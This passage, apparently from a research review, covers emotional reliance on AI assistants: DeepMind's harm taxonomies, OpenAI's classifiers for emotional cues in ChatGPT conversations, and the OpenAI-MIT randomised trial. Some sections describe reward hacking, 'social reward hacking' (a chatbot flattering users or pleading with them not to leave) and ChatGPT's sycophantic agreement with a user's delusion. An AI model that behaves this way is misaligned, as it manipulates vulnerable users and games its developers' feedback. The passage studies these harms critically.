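| Loss of privacy | People confide in a trusted assistant and lose control of what they have told it | Observed or near-term |
| Manipulation and coercion | People defer to an assistant they depend on, whether or not anyone intended it | Observed or near-term |
| Overreliance | People take sensitive problems to a chatbot that may answer badly | Observed or near-term |
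| Violated expectations | People expect a friend or partner, get nonsense and feel betrayed | Observed or near-term |
| False sense of responsibility | People feel guilty about the chatbot's supposed needs and keep checking on it | Observed or near-term |
| Weaker human ties | People come to prefer chatbots to other people | Hypothetical |
| Disorientation | Flattering assistants confirm what people already believe, and people stop trying to understand one another | Hypothetical |
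| Dissatisfaction | Chatbots replace human company without satisfying the need for it | Hypothetical |

When Akbulut and colleagues discuss misplaced trust, they cite the 2021 taxonomy, and their entry on overreliance still concerns a chatbot that gives a bad answer. Their entry on a false sense of responsibility is new, and there they cite the Wisconsin study, whose Replika users had worried about neglecting the chatbot. DeepMind's researchers kept their old account of trust and added the harms of attachment, which the taxonomies had left out. For these harms, they relied heavily on studies that had found them among Replika users.

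Akbulut and colleagues propose remedies for several stages of a product's life. Before adding a humanlike feature, developers should weigh its benefits against the likelihood and severity of harm. They should then test the assistant in a controlled setting and follow users over time, because some effects appear only after repeated use. If a friendly manner leads people to share too much, developers can add privacy protections. If it could make people psychologically dependent, developers may need a way to pass risky conversations to a human professional. Developers can also encourage people to stop and think, for instance by briefly delaying the assistant's advice.

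The most widely supported remedy is for the assistant to disclose that it is an AI. Akbulut and colleagues describe near-consensus on this and cite evidence that people were less willing to endorse health messages labelled as AI-generated. Disclosure helps someone who has been fooled or is too easily persuaded, but it does little for a reliant user who already knows that ChatGPT is software. The delay before advice has the same limitation. A way to reach a human professional seems more promising because it offers the user something besides the chatbot.

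### Counting humanlike behaviour

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an automated way to measure how often a model displays humanlike features. Developers need this information before they can act on a list of such features.

In this method, one language model plays the user. It opens with a prepared message from one of eight scenarios, which cover four areas of use, and talks to the model under test for five turns. The researchers collect hundreds of these conversations for each model. Three other language models then label the tested model's messages for 13 humanlike behaviours, except first-person pronouns, which only need to be counted. The result is a frequency for each behaviour. The researchers applied the method to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Large, from the French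 company Mistral.

Counting these behaviours is useful only if they affect people. To test whether people's impressions followed the frequencies the judges had recorded, the researchers had 1,101 people talk to either a highly humanlike or a minimally humanlike AI system, and compared how human each seemed. The study combines two layers of the evaluation framework DeepMind had proposed in 2023, testing the model by itself and then people's reactions to it.

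Testing a model over several turns is better than asking it a single question, because a model might correctly deny having feelings when asked directly, then claim to know what grief is like four messages into a conversation about a bereavement. Automation also makes the test easy to repeat, which matters because the method is now more useful than the scores, as newer models have since replaced all four of those tested.

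The test measures whether a chatbot behaves like a person and whether people see it as one, but not whether they rely on it emotionally. Its conversations last only five turns, while reliance may take months to develop. The user in these conversations is a language model, which can't become reliant because it has no free time or friendships for a chatbot to displace. OpenAI's researchers also used language models to label conversations, but theirs were real conversations with ChatGPT users.

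### When the relationship changes what the user wants

Unlike simulated users, people change. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) discusses the difficulty this creates for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to.

Alignment usually has two parts. People first tell or show a system what they want, which gives it a reward function, a standard for scoring its behaviour. They then judge and correct that behaviour, and their feedback is the reward signal. To keep the problem manageable, researchers have traditionally assumed that what people want is stable, settled in advance and unaffected by the system. All three assumptions can fail in a close relationship, because the system's behaviour can change both what the user wants and how the user judges the system.

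Suppose that in January the woman wants to make up with her sister, and she gives ChatGPT high ratings when its advice helps. By December the sisters barely speak. She now wants to be soothed, ChatGPT is good at that, and her ratings are higher than ever. A developer who looked only at the ratings would conclude that the product had improved.

Socioaffective alignment means aligning an AI system with human goals while accounting for how the system and the user's social and psychological life affect each other. The word "socioaffective" comes from developmental psychology, where it covers things like empathy, attachment and controlling one's emotions.

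This danger has already appeared in simpler systems. Gabriel and colleagues describe a program learning to play a boat-racing game, in which it earned points by hitting targets along the course. The program found a loop of targets and kept circling it for points, never finishing the race. Researchers use the terms reward hacking or specification gaming when a system follows its instructions literally but defeats their purpose.

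Social reward hacking is the same failure, except that the system exploits a person's feelings instead of the targets. If training rewards a chatbot for long conversations or high ratings, it may learn to get them by flattering people or by making it awkward to say goodbye. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, just as the programmers didn't intend the boat to go in circles. Sycophancy is one form of social reward hacking, and pleading with someone not to leave would be another, even without flattery.

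The idea draws heavily on research on recommender systems. Manzini and colleagues cite work suggesting that these systems may have an incentive to change people's tastes to make them easier to satisfy. The theory goes further than the 2021 taxonomy's brief comparison with video recommendations because it explains how a system could come to shape the preferences its developer uses to judge it.

The theory describes the problem better than it solves it. If the woman wants one thing in January and another in December, a developer still has to decide which to serve. The fact that she hadn't yet come under the chatbot's influence in January doesn't settle the question, because friendship and marriage also change what people want, and nobody thinks a husband should go on serving the preferences his wife had before they met. The theory needs a way to tell growth from manipulation, and it is hard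 to see how a company could do that from conversation logs.

### The charge of paternalism

Someone might reply that none of this is Google's business. The woman is an adult, the comfort is real, and she may have good reasons to prefer a chatbot to her sister. If a company makes its assistant colder for her own good, it overrules her based on a theory about friendship that she may not share. The people who would lose the most are those who credit a chatbot with keeping them alive, as some of the students in the Maples survey did.

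Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant might be a healthier use of someone's attention than social media, and that some evidence suggests AI companions benefit mental health. They warn against assistants that make paternalistic decisions for people. They also concede that someone may turn to an AI precisely because it isn't human, in which case the values of human friendship may be the wrong standard. Their four values come from Western philosophy, and people elsewhere might choose others.

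Manzini and colleagues' low bar answers part of the objection, because it rules out certain wrongs and leaves the rest to the user. Some of their questions go beyond this, such as whether an assistant should warn adults who have been talking for a long time, and whether it should follow people's apparent preferences or their long-term interests. Serving long-term interests requires someone to decide what those are. They suggest that the user and the assistant could decide together, as a doctor and patient do, but leave the details to later research.

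The disagreement is partly about whether the woman's preference is her own. Making the chatbot colder would be disrespectful if she had thought about it and decided that she wanted a chatbot for company, but leaving her preference alone hardly respects her choices if the chatbot created it by telling her that it was lonely. The charge of paternalism therefore has less force against a ban on pretended needs than against limits on warmth or time, since people looking for comfort haven't usually asked to be made to feel guilty.

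A company also can't simply remove humanlike features once people have grown attached. Akbulut and colleagues describe how Replika's developers added safety mechanisms that made the chatbots treat users with less familiarity. Users said they were heartbroken, and some compared the change to losing a loved one. Akbulut and colleagues recommend explaining such changes openly and involving users in them. Deciding which features are acceptable before anyone depends on them would be kinder still, but developers know least about the features' effects at that stage.

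### Whether the research reached Gemini

It is unclear whether Google changed Gemini, its assistant, because of this work. James Manyika, a Google executive, co-wrote the April 2024 paper, so the ideas had reached senior people. The researchers also tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, among other models, for humanlike behaviour, but this doesn't show that anyone altered the next model. The two conference papers make recommendations to developers in general, and Manzini and colleagues name OpenAI's GPT-4o and Microsoft's AutoGen as early examples of advanced assistants.

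Gemini's behaviour alone wouldn't show whether the 2024 work influenced it. Gemini might deny having feelings, for example, for unrelated reasons. Akbulut and colleagues note that developers already trained most general chatbots to disclaim sentience, citing a 2022 paper whose authors include Weidinger and Gabriel. Better evidence would be a test for emotional reliance that Google ran before releasing a model, and a record of what it changed as a result.

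## How OpenAI detected emotional use in ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI has left a fuller public record than Google of how it went from worrying about emotional reliance to measuring signs of it. In May 2024 it introduced advanced voice mode, a feature for talking to ChatGPT aloud. It ran on GPT-4o, which replied in about a third of a second, roughly as fast as a person. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that the voice sighed, paused for breath and became so flirtatious during a live-streamed demonstration that OpenAI cut the sound. They also report that the feature inspired the company's first study of how ChatGPT affected users' emotional wellbeing.

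### What people said to GPT-4o during testing

Between March and June 2024, OpenAI gave versions of GPT-4o to more than 100 red teamers, outside testers who look for faults, and asked them to examine anthropomorphism, among other things. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) reports that during early testing, which included red teaming and internal user tests, some people used language that might show a bond forming, such as "This is our last day together." Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that red teamers thanked the voice more often and told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended.

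People say such things out of politeness or as a joke, so the remarks are weak evidence of attachment. Many of Laura's users also chose a sentimental goodbye in 2005, but Bickmore and Picard had written that line, while OpenAI's testers used their own words. OpenAI said the remarks appeared benign and did not say how many people had made them. It wanted to know what would happen over longer periods and with more varied users.

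Under the heading "Anthropomorphization and emotional reliance", the card repeats the older concern that people may trust a false statement more when they hear it in a humanlike voice. It adds that people who socialise with a model may need other people less, which could help someone lonely but damage healthy friendships. Because users can interrupt ChatGPT whenever they like, OpenAI wondered whether long use might change what people consider polite. The company also warned that a model that remembers personal details and completes tasks could encourage overreliance and dependence.

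In the GPT-4 card of March 2023, "dependence" meant relying on the model to be right. By August 2024, when it published the GPT-4o card, OpenAI was treating emotional reliance as a separate risk, but it had no test or safeguard for it. The GPT-4o card describes a safeguard against the model imitating someone's voice without permission and reports how well it worked. Emotional reliance appears in a separate part on effects on society, where OpenAI promises only to study it further, including how voice combined with ChatGPT's other features might affect behaviour.

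OpenAI's safety researchers carried out that study with a team at MIT. One of them described it to Hill and Valentino-DeVries as "going into the darkness trying to see what you find". The study, which Phang and colleagues published in March 2025, combined an analysis of ordinary ChatGPT use with a randomised trial. The researchers needed a way to detect emotional use in millions of private conversations without anyone reading them.

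### Twenty-five labels

The method, EmoClassifiersV1, is a set of 25 classifiers that each use a language model to answer one question about a conversation. Phang and colleagues drew the questions from earlier research and from data such as the red teamers' conversations with GPT-4o, so the red teaming contributed to both the method and the warning.

1. The program sets aside conversations that aren't in English.
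2. The language model reads each remaining conversation and answers yes or no for five broad labels: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and potential dependence.
3. Each of twenty narrower labels belongs to one or more of the broad ones. If the model has answered yes to at least one of those, the program goes on to the narrower label. Otherwise it records a no without asking.
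4. In the standard version, the model judges messages one at a time. A single yes is enough to give the whole conversation the label.
5. For each user, the program calculates the share of conversations that received each label.

Suppose the woman who quarrels with her sister has ten conversations with ChatGPT in a week and asks for comfort in three of them. If the model classifies all ten correctly, her score for seeking support is 30%. Most people's conversations contain little emotion, so the third step saves a lot of computing.

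The narrower labels cover both sides of the conversation.

| What the model examines | Labels | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A message from the user | 12 | Seeking support; distress when the chatbot is unavailable; preferring the chatbot to people |
| A message from ChatGPT | 6 | Using a pet name; making needy demands; claiming to be sentient |
| A user's message and the reply | 2 | Adopting a title such as "girlfriend"; asking for deeply personal information |

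In the prompt for the label "expression of desire", for example, the researchers tell the language model that its job is to analyse the emotional content of chatbot conversations. They then ask whether a marked message from ChatGPT expresses a wish for something in particular to happen, such as the user carrying on talking. Advice and ordinary curiosity don't count. In the examples they give the model, the correct answer is yes for "I wish you would tell me more about your day" and no for "I hope you have a great day!" For every label, they also tell the model to ignore any story the user wants help writing, to use earlier messages only as context, and to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure".

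Another example in that prompt, "I want to help you with your problem", also counts as a yes, as does a plea for the user to keep talking. Both add equally to the total, although the first is ordinary helpfulness and the second is close to what Replika's lonely character did to its users. Some of the labels for users are just as broad. "Thank you for being here" counts as affectionate language, though plenty of people are polite to software.

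An affective cue therefore indicates something much weaker than emotional reliance. A few labels come closer, such as the one for users telling the chatbot it is easier to talk to than their friends. But even someone who talks to ChatGPT once a month and sees her friends every weekend might say this.

### How the labels can go wrong

If the model wrongly answers no to a broad label, the program may never check the narrower labels under it. Suppose the woman tells ChatGPT about a promotion and ends by saying that she can't wait to talk again tomorrow. One narrower label covers looking forward to future conversations, but the broad labels mostly describe people in difficulty, and she sounds cheerful. If the model answers no to the relevant broad labels, the program never checks her last remark against the narrower one, and the results show the same no as if it had checked and found no match.

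Each stage of labeling can miss relevant conversations, and these losses accumulate. If the broad labels catch 80% of the conversations they should, and a narrower label catches 90% of the relevant ones that reach it, together they find 72%. Happy attachment is probably overrepresented among the missing conversations because it is easier to miss than unhappy attachment.

When the model judges every message separately, longer conversations are more likely to be mislabelled, because one false alarm is enough to label the whole conversation. Suppose the model wrongly answers yes to 1% of messages that contain no cue, and its mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm is just under 10% in a conversation of 10 such messages and about 39% in a conversation of 50 (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Someone who talks for longer would therefore look more emotional even if nothing else about the conversations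 differed.

In practice the mistakes may not be independent. A model that misclassifies someone's sarcasm once may do so every time, which would concentrate the false alarms in fewer conversations.

Phang and colleagues noticed the problem and tried a correction on the trial data, in which heavy users tended to have longer conversations. They replaced each conversation's yes-or-no label with the chance that a random sample of its messages would include at least one positive. With a sample of ten, a conversation with one positive among 50 messages scores 0.2 instead of 1. The heaviest users' scores fell relative to everyone else's, but the overall pattern remained, so false alarms in long conversations don't seem to explain it.

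For the analysis of ordinary ChatGPT use, the researchers changed the fourth step and asked the model about the whole conversation at once. This gave the model one chance to raise a false alarm for each label instead of 50, so the 39% figure does not apply. The model might still miss a single revealing message in a long transcript. Comparing the rates from ordinary use directly with those from the trial is also risky because the methods differed.

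The researchers checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples but published no error rates. They present the results as a general description of how people use ChatGPT, not as reliable labels for individual conversations.

### How the researchers chose the users

Phang and colleagues studied people who used advanced voice mode, expecting real-time speech to encourage emotional use more than typing. They compared two groups.

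The first group, the power users, began in late 2024 with the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages on a given day. The researchers added new people as they reached the top 1,000, and kept everyone in the group even if they hardly used the feature afterwards. The second group, the controls, was a random sample of advanced voice mode users.

Studying power users of voice mode was a sensible way to find rare behaviour, since a random sample of ChatGPT's 400 million weekly users might contain very few people who relied on it emotionally. But it depended on the assumption that the people who used voice mode most also used it most emotionally. The researchers also started tracking these people only after they had become heavy users, so the data can't show how that happened.

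The program applied about 36 million labels to more than 3 million conversations, or roughly twelve per conversation. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary for the general public, describes an analysis of "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions". That figure appears to count labels, but a reader could easily take it for the number of conversations.

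The program worked from written transcripts of the voice conversations. If someone said "I'm fine" while crying, the transcript would contain only the words.

In mid-November 2024 the researchers also showed some users a pop-up survey with 11 multiple-choice questions. Ten were statements to agree or disagree with, such as "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend" or "I will feel upset if ChatGPT's voice changes significantly". The last was about whether ChatGPT had changed how much the person wanted to be with other people. The researchers received 4,076 responses, 2,333 from controls and 1,743 from power users.

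The two groups' answers were similar. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to find talking to it more comfortable than talking face to face, but only a minority of either group held those views. The controls were slightly more likely to say they enjoyed casual conversation with it.

The labels showed a clearer difference. Power users' conversations received every label more often than the controls' did, and some labels more than twice as often. The paper's examples of these large gaps are pet names, demands and expressions of desire, all labels for ChatGPT's messages. ChatGPT did not necessarily start this behavior, because a conversation gets the same label whether the user asks to be called "honey" or ChatGPT uses the name unprompted.

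### A small group with most of the cues

For a closer look, Phang and colleagues kept only the roughly 6,000 power users who had more than 80% of their conversations in English. For each label, they ranked these users from the lowest share of conversations with that label to the highest.

For most labels, the majority of people had the label in few or none of their conversations, for example fewer than 1%. The labels appeared regularly only among the tenth of people with the highest rates, and for a small number of people they appeared in more than half of conversations. The researchers ranked people separately for each label, so the top tenth for pet names may not be the same people as the top tenth for seeking support.

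An average over all users would therefore be misleading. If one person in ten has cues in half of her conversations and the other nine have none, the average is 5%, a rate that none of the ten actually has. A company that tracked only the average could see almost no change while a small group became much more reliant.

A tenth of this group is about 600 people, all of whom were already unusually heavy users of voice mode, so the finding can't be used to estimate how common emotional conversations are among ChatGPT users as a whole. In its summary, OpenAI says that emotional engagement is rare in real-world use, because the vast majority of the conversations it assessed had no affective cues. Even if that holds for all of ChatGPT, many people could still be involved, since one in a thousand of 400 million weekly users is 400,000.

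The scores are also shares of conversations, so someone who often turns to ChatGPT for comfort can still score low. If the woman has 20 comforting conversations a month with ChatGPT and another 180 about work, she scores 10%. Someone who opens ChatGPT only twice a month, both times for comfort, scores 100%.

### People who called ChatGPT a friend

The researchers compared labels with survey answers for about 400 people who mostly spoke English to ChatGPT. Those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend tended to receive the broad labels more often. Their conversations also contained more affection, more requests for support and more remarks that treated ChatGPT as human.

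This comparison is the best evidence that the labels measure something real, because the language model had no access to the survey answers. But part of the link comes from the prompt. To detect loneliness, the model is instructed to look for users who refer to the chatbot as a friend, so someone who calls it a friend in a survey could easily receive that label for saying the same thing in a conversation. The comparison shows that some people's conversations match what they say about ChatGPT, but not whether the friendship is good or bad for them.

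The survey also has the common problem of self-selection. People who are fond of ChatGPT may be more willing to respond, and those embarrassed by their attachment may close the pop-up. The survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, so people who used ChatGPT only on their phones never saw it, even though advanced voice mode was at first available only on phones.

### Three patterns over time

Phang and colleagues also looked at whether people's conversations became more emotional over about three months. They included people who were active on at least 14 days, roughly the more active half of the power users. For each person and label, they calculated the daily share of conversations with that label, then fitted a straight line to the daily figures and used its slope to tell whether the share was rising or falling.

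The cues became less frequent over time for some people, stayed about the same for others, and became more frequent for a small group. Most slopes were flat or slightly downward, which is some evidence against the idea that long use steadily makes everyone more emotionally engaged.

The flat group, however, combines very different people. Someone who never shows a cue has a slope of zero, and so does someone who asks for comfort in 80% of her conversations every day for three months, even though she may be the most reliant user in the study. A straight line can also miss a short crisis in the middle of the three months, such as two weeks of nightly conversations after a bereavement.

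Some of the downward slopes may come from how people entered the study. They joined on a day when they had used voice mode unusually heavily, and for some that may have been an unusually bad day. Their conversations would then become calmer as their lives returned to normal, regardless of what ChatGPT did.

The rising slopes are just as hard to interpret. The researchers did not know what else was happening in these people's lives, so they say they cannot tell whether ChatGPT's behaviour or something like a divorce caused the change.

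### Why voice users showed more cues

Before the main study, Phang and colleagues ran the classifiers on 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024. Most labels appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in typed ones. In the trial, the researchers randomly assigned people to speak or type and found no clear sign that voice users showed more cues, so the earlier difference may not mean that speaking to a chatbot makes people more emotional.

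The researchers suggest that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. That choice alone can create a large difference between voice and text users. Suppose that 20 out of 100 people want comfort and 80 want help with tasks, and that 15 from each group choose voice. Half of the 30 voice users then want comfort, compared with 5 of the 70 text users, or about 7%. The share is seven times as high among voice users, even though voice hasn't changed anyone's behaviour. If people were assigned to voice or text at random, about 20% of both voice and text users would want comfort.

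The newer voice technology doesn't seem to explain the gap either. ChatGPT's older voice feature turned speech into text, produced a written reply and read it aloud, while advanced voice mode handled sound directly and was meant to feel more natural. Conversations with the older feature had slightly more cues on average. The researchers thought people might not yet have got used to the new one.

Self-selection is the most convincing explanation, but the trial does not prove it. Nearly 70% of the participants had never used ChatGPT's voice features before, and some had to discuss topics the researchers had chosen. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that such artificial use probably reduces emotional cues. Voice might still intensify conversations for people who like it and choose it, and a trial that assigns it regardless of preference could miss that effect.

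The result also exposes a weakness in how the researchers chose their power users. They selected heavy voice users because they expected voice to encourage affective use. But if voice mainly attracts people who already want emotional conversations, other people who want the same thing may prefer to type. The study would have left out anyone who only typed, even if they did so every night for a year.

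### What outsiders can check

To protect users' privacy, Phang and colleagues had the program label the conversations without anyone reading them and store only the labels. This meant that nobody could later read the conversations behind a surprising result or check how often the language model had been wrong.

The researchers analysed only English conversations and excluded users who reported being under 18. A cue that is obvious in English may be ordinary politeness in another language, so the same prompts might give quite different results there.

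Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, citing three employees, that some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. The trial may have been too small, but the analysis of 3 million conversations hardly was. The criticism of the design is more reasonable, because the error rates are unpublished and the study relied on voice users.

The researchers published the prompts and those for EmoClassifiersV2, a larger set of 53 classifiers used only on the trial data. Anyone can reuse the method, but only OpenAI can run it on ChatGPT's users. Pat Pataranutaporn of MIT, who worked on the 2025 study, later studied chatbots and mental illness without privileged access to company data. According to *The Chatbot Delusion Crisis*, he and his colleagues instead had language models play the users, drawing on 18 publicly reported cases.

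Outsiders otherwise depend on what companies choose to release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, has warned that companies are more inclined to publish findings that make them look good, according to Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis*. In this case OpenAI did publish unwelcome findings about its heaviest users, but outsiders still can't check them.

Adler has also used the published classifiers. Fortune (2025) describes how he studied the full conversations of Allan Brooks, a Canadian whom ChatGPT had encouraged in a delusion. Brooks believed he had discovered a new kind of mathematics (Wilkins, *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT*). *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* reports that, in a sample of 200 messages, Adler found that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with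 Brooks and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness.

Neither of those labels is in the first set of 25, so they presumably come from the larger one. They also measure sycophancy more than emotional reliance. Adler's exercise shows that an outsider with a transcript can run the classifiers, and that they flag much of a conversation that went badly wrong. Someone would have to run them on ordinary conversations too to learn whether they could pick out such a conversation among millions, because a score of 85% would not signal a problem if ChatGPT agreed with everyone 80% of the time.

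## The OpenAI–MIT randomised trial

Researchers can see from conversation logs that someone often asks ChatGPT for comfort, but not whether ChatGPT has made that person lonelier. To find out, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a randomised trial alongside the analysis of ordinary use. In such a trial, researchers assign people to conditions at random, so the groups should be alike at the start. If the groups differ at the end, the difference must be due to the conditions or to luck.

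The trial is best known for finding that people who used ChatGPT more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers did not randomise how much people used it, only setting a daily minimum and leaving them free to do more. They randomised how people talked to ChatGPT and what they talked about, and neither made a detectable difference.

### Nine groups and four questionnaires

Fang and colleagues enrolled 2,539 adults in the United States and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to text, neutral voice or engaging voice. Both voice groups used advanced voice mode, which the researchers had instructed to be reserved in the neutral version and livelier and more expressive in the engaging one.

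The researchers also assigned each person one of three kinds of conversation. People in the open-ended condition could talk about anything. Those in the personal condition received daily prompts about their own lives, such as what they felt grateful for, while those in the non-personal condition received daily prompts on subjects like history and technology. With three modes and three kinds of conversation, the trial had nine groups.

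About 109 people per group completed the trial, 981 in all. They had 31,857 conversations with ChatGPT, slightly more than one per person per day. The researchers used questionnaires to measure four outcomes.

| Outcome | Scale | Range | A higher score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Eight questions from the UCLA Loneliness Scale | 1–4 | More loneliness |
| Socialisation | Six questions from the Lubben Social Network Scale | 0–5 | More contact with family and friends |
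| Emotional dependence | Nine questions from the Affective Dependence Scale | 1–5 | More craving for the chatbot and distress without it |
| Problematic use | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 1–5 | More compulsive use that harms daily life |

Participants reported all of this about themselves, and someone ashamed of needing a chatbot may not admit it. The socialisation scale also measures things that change slowly, such as how many friends a person could call on for help. A participant could start turning down invitations in the third week of the trial and still have the same number of friends at the end.

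### How the regression works

A regression estimates how an outcome differs between people who differ in one respect but are alike in the others that the researchers measured. In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, the main one took this form:

$$\text{final} = b_0 + b_1\,\text{start} + b_2\,\text{neutral} + b_3\,\text{engaging} + b_4\,\text{personal} + b_5\,\text{nonpersonal} + b_6\,\text{use} + b_7\,\text{age} + b_8\,\text{sex} + e$$

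"Final" and "start" are a person's scores on one of the four scales at the end and the beginning of the trial. "Neutral" is 1 for someone assigned the neutral voice and 0 otherwise, and the next three terms work the same way. Someone who typed and could discuss anything has a 0 for all four, so the regression compares the other conditions with that one. "Use" is the average time a person spent with ChatGPT each day, and *e* is the part of the final score that the other terms don't explain. The researchers also multiplied condition by use to see whether a condition affected light and heavy users differently.

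The researchers assigned conditions at random, so the four condition terms, *b*₂ to *b*₅, can estimate causal effects. But *b*₆ describes only an association, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot.

For emotional dependence, *b*₆ was 0.10 per standard deviation of daily use. A standard deviation measures how widely people differ, and in many groups about one person in six is more than one standard deviation above the average. Someone who used ChatGPT one standard deviation more than a similar participant therefore tended to finish 0.10 points higher on the five-point scale, which is about the effect of answering one of the nine questions one step higher. People who used ChatGPT more also tended to finish lonelier, with less social contact and more problematic use.

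A tenth of a point is small, but as with the affective cues, the average may conceal large changes in a few people.

### Three surprising results that did not last

The first version also reported that, among people who had used ChatGPT for the same amount of time, those who typed did worse than those who spoke. It found the engaging voice no worse than the neutral one, although OpenAI had worried about a warm, expressive voice when it released GPT-4o. It also reported that, among heavy users, people who discussed impersonal subjects became more dependent than people who could discuss anything.

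Comparing typing with speaking at equal daily use can mislead, because use is measured after people are assigned to one or the other and may depend on which they were assigned. Suppose that the mode has no effect on loneliness, but that people find it easier to keep talking than to keep typing. A lonely person would type for 8 minutes a day or talk for 12, and a contented person would type for 4 or talk for 8. Among people who average 8 minutes, everyone who types is lonely and everyone who talks is contented, so typing would wrongly appear to cause loneliness.

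The result for impersonal conversation could have a similar explanation. Someone who had to discuss history every day and still talked for far longer than required may have been unusually keen on ChatGPT to begin with, whereas a long conversation about oneself takes less enthusiasm. Alternatively, people who discussed facts may have come to rely on ChatGPT for practical help, which might have raised their dependence scores. The trial wasn't designed to tell these explanations apart.

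A table in the first version gives another reason to doubt it. The table lists 981 observations but 4,896 degrees of freedom, which should equal the observations minus the coefficients in the formula. With nine coefficients, the figure should be 972. If the software had counted every participant five times, it would be exactly 4,896 (5 × 981 − 9). This is an inference from two numbers, and the table may simply contain a misprint. But if participants were counted five times, the apparent margin of error shrank by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, making the results look more than twice as precise as they were. A difference that seemed to have a 3% probability of arising by chance would really have had a probability of about 33%.

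The first version also contained a mixed-effects model, a type of regression that accounts for repeated answers from the same person. In that model, no mode or kind of conversation had a significant effect. The revised paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports no significant effects from any of the conditions. Anyone who cites the trial to show that voice protects people from dependence, or that impersonal conversation causes it, is relying on a superseded version.

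The conditions may still have had effects too small for the trial to detect. With about 327 people in each mode, a comparison of two modes would usually miss a difference smaller than about a fifth of a standard deviation. Adjusting for starting scores would lower that threshold somewhat. The trial could also have missed effects on people who choose voice for themselves.

### Why heavy use may not cause loneliness

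After the revision, heavy use was still linked to worse outcomes in every condition. Phang and colleagues also found signs of dependence among very heavy users when they analysed ordinary ChatGPT use. But lonely people may use a chatbot more, as Google DeepMind's researchers had warned in 2024, so the link does not show that heavy use makes people lonely.

Suppose the woman who quarrels with her sister joins the trial, and in the second week the sisters stop speaking. By the end of the month, the quarrel has made her lonelier and led her to talk to ChatGPT more. Adjusting for her starting loneliness score doesn't account for this, because she wasn't lonely when she filled in the first questionnaire.

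The adjustment can also fail for people who were already lonely. A questionnaire records how someone feels when they answer it, which may not be how they usually feel. Two participants might both start with a loneliness score of 2.5, though one is usually at 3 and was having a good week, and the other is usually at 2 and was having a bad one. By the end of the month both have drifted back to normal, which statisticians call regression to the mean. If people who are usually lonely also use ChatGPT more, the gap between the two final scores will be associated with use, and the adjustment can't account for it because the starting scores were identical.

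Dropout could also distort the link, since only 39% of the people who enrolled completed the trial. Perhaps heavy users who felt fine were more likely to leave because they had busy lives and lost interest in the daily task. The heavy users who remained would then be lonelier than heavy users in general. Dropout also weakens the randomised comparisons, because groups that started out alike may have become different if different kinds of people left each one.

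Finally, everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the researchers couldn't separate its effect on average loneliness from the effects of the season or of taking part in a study. Adding a group without a chatbot would not have isolated the effect of heavy use, because participants with ChatGPT would still have chosen how much to use it.

A more direct test would assign some people to use ChatGPT for five minutes a day and others for half an hour. Another option is to compare the groups as randomly assigned, however much each person used the product. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) did this in a six-week trial of a wellbeing app called Flourish, comparing everyone assigned to the app, including those who barely opened it, with a control group. This method measures the effect of being given an app without confusing that effect with the reasons some people use it more, but it can't show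 how the app affects its heaviest users.

These problems don't show that heavy use is harmless. Both explanations could be true: a lonely person might turn to ChatGPT, see less of their friends as a result and become lonelier. Heavy users did worse on all four outcomes, but that doesn't help much in telling the explanations apart, because someone going through a bad month would probably do worse on all four anyway.

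### What the press and the researchers said

*Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, a news summary with the line that ChatGPT "may ease loneliness but increase dependence", says that both studies associated ChatGPT with reduced loneliness. But the analysis of ordinary use included only one survey, mostly about how people saw ChatGPT, so it can't show that anyone's loneliness fell. The trial had no control group, so people's loneliness scores could have fallen for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. The summary mentions the missing control group, but only several sentences after its claim about reduced loneliness.

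The trial's design does not support the conclusion that ChatGPT relieves loneliness or that it causes it, though a reader could draw either conclusion from the trial.

The OpenAI and MIT Media Lab researchers were more careful in their joint announcement, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*. They described the links with heavy use as "correlations, while not causal" and advised against generalising. They noted that the findings had not yet been peer-reviewed, that the participants spoke English and lived in the US, and that changes in wellbeing may take longer than a month to appear.

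The announcement describes the conditions less carefully. It says that impersonal conversations "tended to increase emotional dependence, especially with heavy usage", a causal claim that the revised paper no longer supports.

### A trial of how friendly a chatbot should be

The strongest later evidence comes from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with its user. Hannah Rose Kirk had also worked on the theory of socioaffective alignment, and the trial tests a central concern in that work, that a chatbot people like at first may change what they want.

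A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a pattern in those numbers, called a steering vector, that corresponds to seeking a relationship. Adding the vector made the model joke, express emotions, claim to have had experiences and take a personal interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers could vary how much of the vector they added, and users couldn't easily undo the effect by asking the chatbot to behave differently.

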